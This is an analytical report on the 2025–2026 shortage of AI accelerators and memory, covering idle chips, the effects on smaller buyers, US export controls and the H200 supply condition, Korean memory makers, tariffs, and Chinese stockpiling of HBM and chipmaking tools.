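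Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. That leaves between 4 and 8 million waiting to be installed. Even the low end of that range is more than twice as many as OpenAI was using.

Growth explains most of this. If the number of chips in the world triples every year and each takes three months to install, about 24% of all the chips ever sold are waiting to be installed at any given time. If the number grew by 10% a year, only about 2% would be waiting.

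The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. This suggests that 8 million is too high, although a company without power can wait much longer.

Chips waiting for power differ from withheld chips in their owner's motive. Microsoft loses money every month that a chip sits in storage, so it has good reason to connect the chip as soon as possible. A company that withholds chips could use them or rent them out now, but gives up that income so that a rival goes without.

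A rival may not care why another company's chips are idle. Suppose company A has 100 accelerators but won't have the electricity to run them for six months, while company B has electricity but no accelerators. If A lent its chips to B, they would do 600 chip-months of work that would otherwise be lost. A might refuse because its racks don't fit B's building, or because moving them twice would use up most of the six months. It might also refuse because it doesn't want to help B, in which case it is withholding the chips even though it can't run them itself. The best evidence of withholding would be a refused offer that was clearly worth more to A than leaving the chips in storage.

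Companies can keep fewer chips waiting in storage by securing power first. Anthropic's strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", and some of its power and data center arrangements run for 20 years. But this could leave reserved power unused while another company's chips wait for a connection.

Power and permits could become a bigger constraint than chips in some places. After the American elections of November 2026, OpenAI discussed revising its forecast of its 2027 capacity because newly elected politicians favor restrictions on data centers, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). If its data centers open late, OpenAI could end up with idle accelerators too.

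### Buyers who are nobody's target

Small companies and universities mostly rent their computing power. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. A research grant that used to pay for 1,000 hours would now pay for about 770. Universities have to compete with the labs for the same accelerators, even though the labs have no reason to want them to do less research.

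This pressure could get much worse. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power. Their computing power quadruples every year, while the world total triples. The table shows the results for a starting world total of 100.

| Year | World total | Two labs | Everyone else | Growth for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | |
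| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 1.3 times |

Everyone else is hardly affected at first, but by the fifth year their growth has almost stopped. In the sixth, the two labs would need more computing power than exists. The labs' growth would have to slow before then, so the table is not a forecast. But it does show that two labs could crowd out everyone else just by growing faster than the supply, even if they left no chips idle.

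Small cloud companies can benefit from the shortage if they already have hardware. TensorWave, for example, now has a six-year contract with OpenAI. But a start-up that would have rented the accelerators OpenAI is using has to look elsewhere. Small clouds without a large customer have more trouble getting loans and hardware, since lenders and suppliers want to know who will pay for the hardware.

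The biggest owners, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, now control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the total grew so fast that everyone else also owns far more than before. If everyone else's share had fallen from 40% to 33% during 2025 alone, while the world total tripled, they would have ended the year with about two and a half times as much computing power as they started with.

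Phone and PC makers face higher memory prices with less money to absorb them. Makers of expensive phones can usually raise their prices, but makers of cheap ones may have to stop selling them. Suppose the memory in a $150 phone used to cost $20. At three and a half times the price, it costs $70, and the maker has to raise the phone's price by a third to cover the difference. For a $1,000 phone with $60 worth of memory, the same rise in memory prices adds only 15%. MediaTek and Qualcomm have reportedly cut phone chip shipments, which suggests that some phones have already disappeared from the market, though weaker demand may explain part of the cuts.

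Memory is a tiny part of the cost of a car, so carmakers can afford to pay several times as much for it. But they can't sell a car with a chip missing, and many use older kinds of memory that memory manufacturers would like to stop producing. Samsung's decision to extend DDR4 production probably helped carmakers, but they remain vulnerable if other manufacturers stop.

### Higher cost, delay and exclusion

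The table separates exclusion from the milder effects of higher cost and delay.

| Group | Higher cost | Delay | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five largest labs | Yes, especially for hardware rented at short notice | Yes, with usage limits and postponed products | No, although SpaceX could cut off part of Anthropic's supply in 2027 |
| Smaller labs and AI start-ups | Yes, through higher rents | Likely | Possible, but failures are hard to observe |
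| AMD and Broadcom's large customers | Probably | Possible | No, given the size of their deals |
| Small accelerator designers | Yes | Likely | Plausible but unproven |
| Small cloud companies | Yes | Likely for those without a large customer | Unproven |
| Universities | Yes, through higher rents | Likely | Probable for the most expensive research |
| Phone and PC makers | Yes | Some | Probable for some of the cheapest products |
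| Carmakers | Yes, but they can afford it | Unclear | Unclear |

The damage falls mostly on buyers with little money, whether or not they compete with the companies buying up the hardware. A maker of $150 phones is in more danger of leaving its market than Anthropic is, though a plan to shut rivals out should have hurt Anthropic more.

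## American export controls and priority for American buyers

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have far fewer American accelerators than they could afford, largely because American law limits what Nvidia and AMD may sell them. A company that wants to keep memory from a rival has to outbid it, but a government can forbid the sale, and the seller then bears most of the immediate cost.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these export controls and can also stop sales by foreign companies. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad may need an American license if its maker used American technology or tools, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses them. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes how this forces other countries to comply with American strategy, whatever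 their own laws allow.

### Controls since 2022

| Date | Main change for sales to China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | License requirement for the fastest accelerators |
| October 2023 | Wider coverage, including slower versions made for China |
| December 2024 | License requirement for HBM |
| April 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20, relaxed that summer |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips |
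| November 2026 | License requirement for data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies |

The 2022 controls covered accelerators that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections between chips. BIS extended the controls to those versions a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at calculation but still had fast memory.

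In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule covers HBM stacks that transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A 100-square-millimeter stack reaches that limit at 200 gigabytes per second, and each of the six stacks on an H200 delivers about 800 gigabytes per second. Because of the foreign direct product rule, the limit also applies to stacks from South Korea.

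The HBM rule matters most to Chinese companies that design their own accelerators, such as Huawei, because they need HBM stacks that haven't yet been packaged with a processor. Once TSMC has mounted the stacks beside a processor, the accelerator rules apply instead. A license for one H200 therefore also lets 141 gigabytes of HBM into China.

### The supply condition on H200 sales

Until January 2026, BIS's default was to refuse licenses for chips like the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips below limits on both memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

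| Accelerator | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| *Limit* | *21,000* | *6,500* | |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

The MI325X falls just under both limits, which suggests that BIS chose the chips first and the numbers afterwards.

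An exporter also has to certify that the sale won't delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times", or divert foundry capacity (contract chip production, such as TSMC's) that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The computing power that China receives from a given chip model may not exceed half of what American customers have received from it.

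That last limit is looser than it looks because BIS counts American deliveries from the model's launch, so the allowance for an older chip can be large. If American customers have bought a million H200s since 2024, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China in 2026 even if Americans bought none that year. The cap limits China's share of a model's total deliveries but doesn't protect American buyers from a shortage in any particular month.

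The ban on delays is stricter, but Nvidia could satisfy it even while demand exceeds its supply, because the rule doesn't set a length for normal lead times. If American customers usually wait nine months, a delivery in the ninth month is on time, even if a shortage causes the wait.

The condition doesn't mention memory or packaging, which is a serious gap during a memory shortage. If using HBM for an H200 delays one of Nvidia's own American orders, the ban on delays applies. But if that HBM would otherwise have gone to AMD, or the wafers would have become ordinary memory for an American server builder, Nvidia could probably still truthfully certify compliance.

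The American government also collects money on these sales. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow them in exchange for a 25% fee. The chips go from Taiwan to the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff and undergo testing before continuing to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips pass through the United States and are taxed as imports.

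### The GAIN AI Act

The supply condition grew out of a bill that Congress did not pass. Senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to make chip companies serve American customers first. The Senate included it in its annual defense bill, which passed 77 to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version had no such provision, and Congress dropped it from the final text, as Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) had predicted.

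Press reports disagreed on which foreign buyers would have had to wait. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* included allies among them. The site's later *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* described a requirement that applied to exports to China and other countries under American arms restrictions.

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill, while Microsoft supported it. Both companies had commercial reasons, since Nvidia wanted to choose its customers and Microsoft, a huge buyer of accelerators, would have gained priority over its foreign competitors. The bill would not have settled which American company came first, a question that later arose in requests for government allocation.

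The White House sided with Nvidia. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the bill because China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips. The administration also worried that the bill would hinder its plan to sell American technology abroad. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* adds that the bill would have restricted even older chips that posed no threat to national security.

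A month after the bill failed, much of it became regulation. In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, a July 2026 press release, Banks said the H200 rule contained the "core principles" of GAIN AI. That fairly describes the supply condition, though Banks had an interest in claiming success. A regulation is easier to undo than a law because BIS can change it without a vote in Congress.

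### The rules at the end of 2026

By November 2026 the government was tightening the rules again. A Chinese company that cannot import an accelerator can often rent one in another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, advanced chips have needed a license if they go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

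The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Qualifying American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption gives American companies an advantage even over firms that have nothing to do with China.

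Congress was considering three more measures in December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the defense bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that exports of weaker chips would not undermine American supply or divert foundry capacity. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment.

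The bills were not yet law on December 8, when Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. The bills gained support after lawmakers questioned Huang about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that denies wrongdoing. The new support therefore came from fears about smuggling and espionage, even though one of the bills also protects American supply.

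### When a chip for China costs an American buyer one

Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, used chip scarcity to argue for GAIN AI in September 2025. MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* includes the group's statement, in which Carson said that because chips were scarce, "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use". If that is right, the government can use a single rule to deny hardware to China and supply American companies.

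Opponents played down the risk of a shortage in the United States, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Nvidia's own statements have since weakened that objection. But Carson's claim is still too broad, because blocking a sale helps an American buyer only if the Chinese order would have used something the American order lacks.

| Input | H200 | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 5-nanometer family | 5-nanometer family | 3-nanometer family |
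| Type of HBM | HBM3E | HBM3E | HBM4 |

The H200 and Blackwell chips compete directly for supply because they need the same kind of memory and similar processor lines. As Nvidia's customers move to Vera Rubin, the competition for processors should fade, since TSMC cannot quickly turn an older line into a 3-nanometer one. The competition for memory should last longer, because HBM3E and HBM4 both start as DRAM wafers, and a memory maker with enough notice can produce less of one and more of the other. The January rule names foundry capacity but not memory, so it leaves out the competition that is more likely to persist.

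AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. They contain about 85 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for some 290,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, or around 5% of the number Nvidia would need to sell to meet its revenue forecast for the next fiscal year. The stored chips' combined computing power is about half of what Anthropic was using in December 2025.

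The figure of 600,000 is uncertain. Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the quarter to October 25. If those sales included all the stored chips, their average price would have been at most $4,000, far too little for an H200. Unless the estimate is wrong, most of the chips were sold in other quarters or still belonged to Nvidia.

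Timing also determines who benefits from a ban. If the government blocks a Chinese order before production starts, the memory maker can use the wafers for another customer. After production, the memory is inside an H200, and an American company benefits only if it wants an H200 and has the electricity to run it.

### How a ban strands reserved supply

The H20 is the clearest example of a ban that came too late to redirect supply. Nvidia had ordered components for it long before the government imposed the license requirement in April 2025. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but the charge came to $4.5 billion because the company could reuse some of the materials.

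The loss doesn't mean Nvidia was careless. Suppose a chip costs 10 to make, sells for 40 and becomes worthless if China is closed to it. Suppose also that Nvidia expects demand for 100 chips, with a standard deviation of 30.

| Chance of a ban | Best order |
|---|---|
| 0% | 120 |
| 20% | 115 |
| 50% | 100 |

Even if a ban has a 50% chance of happening, the company should order as many chips as it expects to sell in an open market, because the profit on each sale is much larger than the cost of an unsold chip. Uncertainty about future controls therefore does little to reduce the number of chips a seller reserves for China. If the ban comes, the memory and processor capacity in those chips may be wasted.

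Nvidia reduced the waste somewhat by selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the quarter after the charge. But few American companies would want a chip that Nvidia had deliberately made slow. An H200 is easier to sell outside China, because the January rule allows exports only of models that were already on sale in the United States.

In November 2026 Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". A company that expects the rules to keep changing has good reason to reserve parts it can use in chips for any country.

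### Keeping a lead in computing power

The best argument for denying China advanced chips applies even without a shortage. Computing power largely determines how many large models a country's labs can train and how many people and AI agents they can serve. Banks said the winner of the AI race would "determine the future of global military superiority". Advanced chips are also easier to control than ideas or researchers because few companies can make them. Scissors and Wong (2026) argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

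Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies have 20, a lead of five to one. If Nvidia makes 10 extra units for China, the lead falls to 3.3 to one. If Nvidia instead diverts 10 units from American buyers, American companies have 90 units and Chinese companies have 30, a lead of three to one. Most of the change comes from China's gain, so someone who cares mainly about the lead should oppose the sale even when chips are plentiful. The shortage matters much more to an American company waiting for those 10 units.

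This argument assumes that China cannot replace the chips it is denied. If Chinese companies made 8 units of their own because they couldn't buy 10 from Nvidia, the ban would preserve very little of the lead, and their factories would probably do better the next year.

### Nvidia's case against surrendering the market

Nvidia argues that Huawei would replace it in China if the United States forced it out of the market. Huawei would get the revenue and the developers, and might later compete with Nvidia in other countries. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips write software for them, which makes it harder for Huawei to win those customers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang as telling Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". According to BIS, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave a similar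 reason for allowing H200 sales, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The shortage weakens part of this case. China's $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter. As long as demand elsewhere exceeds supply, a lost sale in China costs the company little, because it can usually use the same memory in another product and sell that instead. The argument about helping Huawei is stronger, since a competitor that gains customers during the shortage may keep them afterwards.

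But Huawei also needs HBM, so the HBM controls make it harder for Huawei to serve the customers that the chip controls send its way. Together the two policies could hold back Chinese computing power for longer than either would alone, though they also give China a strong reason to make its own HBM.

Washington approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted the imports because it wanted to rely less on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. Beijing's restrictions complicate the arguments both for and against export controls, since Nvidia cannot keep a market that the Chinese government is closing, and American policy has not caused all of China's shortage.

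### Containment, as Beijing sees it

The Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to hold back its economy in the name of national security. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its objection to the three export bills in July 2026. Most of the affected companies work in shopping, games, advertising or cloud services. The limits are based on chip speed, so they apply to a hospital's data center as well as an army's.

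American texts provide some support for this view. BIS wrote that the H200 conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which is a broader aim than keeping chips away from the military. GAIN AI went further and, according to Mondaq's summary, would have required exporters to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home market. That condition would have protected American companies from competition, whatever its other effects. The 25% tariff is also hard to explain as a security measure, because paying it does not make a dangerous chip safer.

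There is still a security case for the controls despite this. The same accelerator can run a shopping site or help design a weapon, and American officials have little way of knowing which it will do after it reaches China. Controls on speed are crude partly because controls on use are so hard to enforce. But the evidence of intent is much clearer here than in any of the accusations against OpenAI or Nvidia. American officials openly say they want to limit a rival's computing power, and they accept lost sales to do it.

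### South Korea's position

Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's HBM, so the American rule of December 2024 mainly restricted Korean exports. The two companies have little choice but to comply, because they depend on American equipment to make memory and American companies are their most important HBM customers.

The shortage has reduced the sales lost by complying with the controls. Samsung sold some HBM to Chinese customers before the rule. It would have had trouble replacing those customers in a glut, but in late 2026 it had no HBM to spare. The controls could hurt Korea much more if demand falls and China is the only large market with unmet needs.

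Samsung also makes NAND flash in Xi'an, China, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. The 2022 controls restricted the American tools that these plants need. The US government gave the companies a one-year exemption and made it open-ended in 2023. In August 2025 it announced that the exemption would end on December 31, and it then reportedly approved tool shipments for 2026 only. Annual approval makes it hard for the companies to plan, because a factory's equipment may run for a decade.

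Those licenses also affect American buyers. Press estimates have attributed a third or more of SK hynix's DRAM output to its Wuxi plant. Since SK hynix has 28.7% of world DRAM revenue, the plant may account for roughly a tenth of the world's supply, mostly ordinary DRAM. If Washington refused the tools and output fell, PC makers and cloud companies in the United States would pay more for memory. Unlike a ban on selling finished accelerators to China, which can free memory for American buyers, a ban on tools for Korean plants in China can leave them with less.

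The MATCH Act could increase this risk, depending on how it treats foreign-owned plants. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld lawmakers had softened the bill, but that it would still block several important advanced tools that companies are currently allowed to sell to China.

### Tariffs on memory

Tariffs could hurt American buyers even more directly. In January 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said memory makers could either build in the United States or pay a 100% tariff. But new American factories would take years to relieve the shortage.

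Suppose a memory chip sells for $50 everywhere and the United States adds a 100% tariff. In a shortage, the maker has no reason to cut its price to keep American customers, as it might in a glut, because buyers in other countries will pay $50. American buyers then have to pay $100 in total or go without. A tariff like this would put them at a disadvantage to foreign buyers, while the H200 rule is supposed to give them priority.

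The damage from a tariff on memory would depend on which products it covered and which buyers were exempt. Much of America's memory arrives inside finished servers and PCs, so a tariff on loose chips alone would not cover it. But that tariff would raise costs for companies that assemble servers in the United States and give them a reason to move the work abroad. Exempting data centers would protect the largest buyers but leave smaller manufacturers paying the tariff.

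South Korea had obtained some protection before Lutnick's threat. In a November 2025 trade agreement, the United States promised it chip tariff terms no less favorable than those in any later deal with a partner whose chip trade was at least as large, which in practice meant Taiwan. This keeps Samsung and SK hynix from getting worse terms than Taiwanese companies. But Taiwan mainly sells processors, so a high tariff on memory could satisfy the promise and still fall mostly on Korea.

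## Stockpiling by China and reserves in other states

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced limits on sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply fully. Between those dates, Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. That was more than half of the 13 million foreign stacks the analysis estimates Chinese companies collected.

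### Why a control starts a rush

A buyer that expects to lose a supplier compares the cost of storing a part now with the price of buying it later. For HBM, the later price is high. Chinese companies that buy it through unofficial channels can pay several times more than the legal price, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

Suppose a stack costs $100 now and will cost $300 if a control takes effect. Storing it costs 3% a month in interest and lost value.

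| Chance of a control | Expected later price | Supply worth storing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $140 | 11 months |
| 50% | $200 | 23 months |
| 100% | $300 | 37 months |

A rumor of an export rule is enough to start stockpiling. Huawei, Baidu and Tencent were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the U.S. rule appeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies are stockpiling HBM2E chips ahead of new U.S. export rules*. Chinese customers provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

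A rush to buy before a deadline appears in trade data as a jump in imports followed by a collapse. If a country normally imports 100 stacks a month and buys an extra year's supply in the last three months before the deadline, its imports rise to 500 a month and then stop for a year. The average over the 15 months is still 100 a month, so anyone who looks only at the jump will overestimate demand.

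The collapse in imports is better evidence of stockpiling than the jump, because imports can also jump when prices rise, new factories open, or buyers fear an ordinary shortage, as Chinese phone makers did in 2026. Customs figures also miss smuggling. Epoch AI tried to estimate it from the monthly revenue of two distributors suspected of sending Samsung's HBM to China, counting all revenue above the normal level as smuggled memory, but it calls the result highly speculative. In 2025, SemiAnalysis concluded from the same companies' falling revenue that this route had closed.

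### How long the HBM lasted

Samsung had spare HBM in 2024 because it had failed to win much business from Western accelerator makers. HBM takes months to produce, so most of the 7 million stacks must have been finished or in production before the announcement, probably because both sides expected the rule.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks and that faulty packaging ruined a fifth of the stacks the company used.

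| Huawei's HBM | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Share of the stockpile | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 Ascend 910B accelerators | 1.5 million |
| Used in 610,000 Ascend 910C accelerators | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining HBM stacks were enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them up in 2026. According to TrendForce, sources told CSIS that Huawei estimated it had enough HBM for a year of production.

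HBM is useless without processors, which Huawei had also stockpiled. It obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Each 910C accelerator needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM, so the dies would be enough for about 1.45 million accelerators and the HBM for about 1.6 million.

These stocks let Huawei increase production. Patel and colleagues estimate that it made 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, the first full year under the HBM rule.

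### Huawei's memory limit in 2026

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected production to fall once the foreign HBM ran out. It forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million Ascends for 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
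|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Low-power DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The two forecasts nearly agree on how many accelerators Chinese HBM could support. SemiAnalysis was wrong about the total mainly because it dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, while Huawei designed an accelerator, the 950PR, around it. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. It is meant for processing the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but less movement of data than writing the answer does.

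Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM now looks too high. Popa reported that in late October 2026 CXMT was still up to two months away from limited production of HBM3E, and that only 20% to 30% of its chips worked. About 70% of SK hynix's chips work, so CXMT needs roughly two to three and a half times as many wafers to make the same amount of usable memory. According to one person's account of the tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3.

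Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relays a Korean report that even CXMT's HBM3 was unlikely to reach mass production in 2026. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* says CXMT has begun making HBM3E, but only in small quantities. Downing (2026) writes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. Yet Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. The memory could have come from early Chinese production, smugglers or older stock.

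If no Chinese HBM arrived in time, Huawei's total would fall to about 1.26 million accelerators, and their combined computing power by only about 14%. In 2026 Huawei depends much more on low-power memory and leftover foreign parts than on CXMT's HBM.

Even 1.5 million Ascend chips would provide only about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost Huawei over $40 billion and still bring it to only about 11% of Nvidia's output, because each Huawei chip will be so much weaker than Nvidia's by then.

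The shortage has already made AI chips more expensive for Chinese buyers. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive.

### Chipmaking tools

Chinese companies have also stockpiled chipmaking machines. A rush to buy these machines can weaken export controls for much longer than a rush to buy HBM, because a lithography machine can print chips for many years, while a stack of HBM goes into only one accelerator.

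China has stockpiled 343 immersion DUV machines, according to *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). These machines shine deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water and belong to the generation before EUV. Shilov cites a claim that 270 machines from ASML can make 7-nanometer processors. To make these processors, factories print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips.

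The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that China may have received up to 90 DUV machines a year, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026). At that rate, 343 machines would be almost four years' worth of purchases. Many are probably already running in factories, which would make "stockpile" a misleading word for them. But Gerke writes in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that China has hoarded enough equipment for several years of expansion.

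China provided 41% of ASML's revenue in 2024 and 33% in 2025, which fits a rush of buying followed by a partial slowdown. A third of the revenue of the world's leading lithography company is still a large sum, so Chinese chipmakers were probably expanding as well as stockpiling.

Gaps between countries' export controls made China's stockpiling easier. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from its own controls and expects their governments to adopt similar ones. Those controls can come six months later or not at all, and in the meantime Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, after buying almost none in 2022.

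CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to put it on a trade blacklist. By September 2025 Washington still hadn't done so.

China's stockpiled chipmaking tools have sustained production better than its stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) did. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. It would need at most 20,000 of those to make millions of Ascend dies a month. But SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to keep fitting about twice as many transistors as SMIC's into the same area through 2030.

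### Orders for chips Nvidia may still sell

By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards for over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is meant for powerful desktop computers and is slow enough to comply with American export rules. Chinese orders totaled more than 6 million cards, although Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027.

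Nvidia told its partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. That encourages buyers to order more than they need, which is known as shortage gaming. A company that needs 50,000 cards and expects to get 10% of its order has to ask for 500,000. If every buyer did this, orders for 6 million cards would reflect a need for only 600,000.

Some of the demand is certainly real. Chinese companies had avoided a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it cost too much for its performance. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the card's price in China doubled after Nvidia discontinued it. One company listed in Shenzhen has disclosed that it agreed to buy 20,000 of the new cards, and warned that deliveries could be late or smaller than planned.

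No buyer had built a stockpile from these orders by the end of 2026, as some had from the HBM purchases. Nvidia planned to send the first samples in December and start commercial shipments in early 2027, so a new American rule could still stop nearly all of the deliveries.

### The chips Beijing keeps out

The Chinese government restricts purchases of the H200s that Washington allows, which suggests it is not simply trying to hoard American hardware. In July 2026 it told companies they could buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they applied and gave their reasons (*China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, The Straits Times, 2026). That month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

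ByteDance and Tencent received the first approved deliveries of H200s in August. Each was understood to have an American license for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had still not been approved.

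An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equal about 600,000 H100s, or two-thirds of what Huawei will probably produce in 2026.

Chinese companies clearly want Nvidia's H200 chips. A server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, three times as much as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

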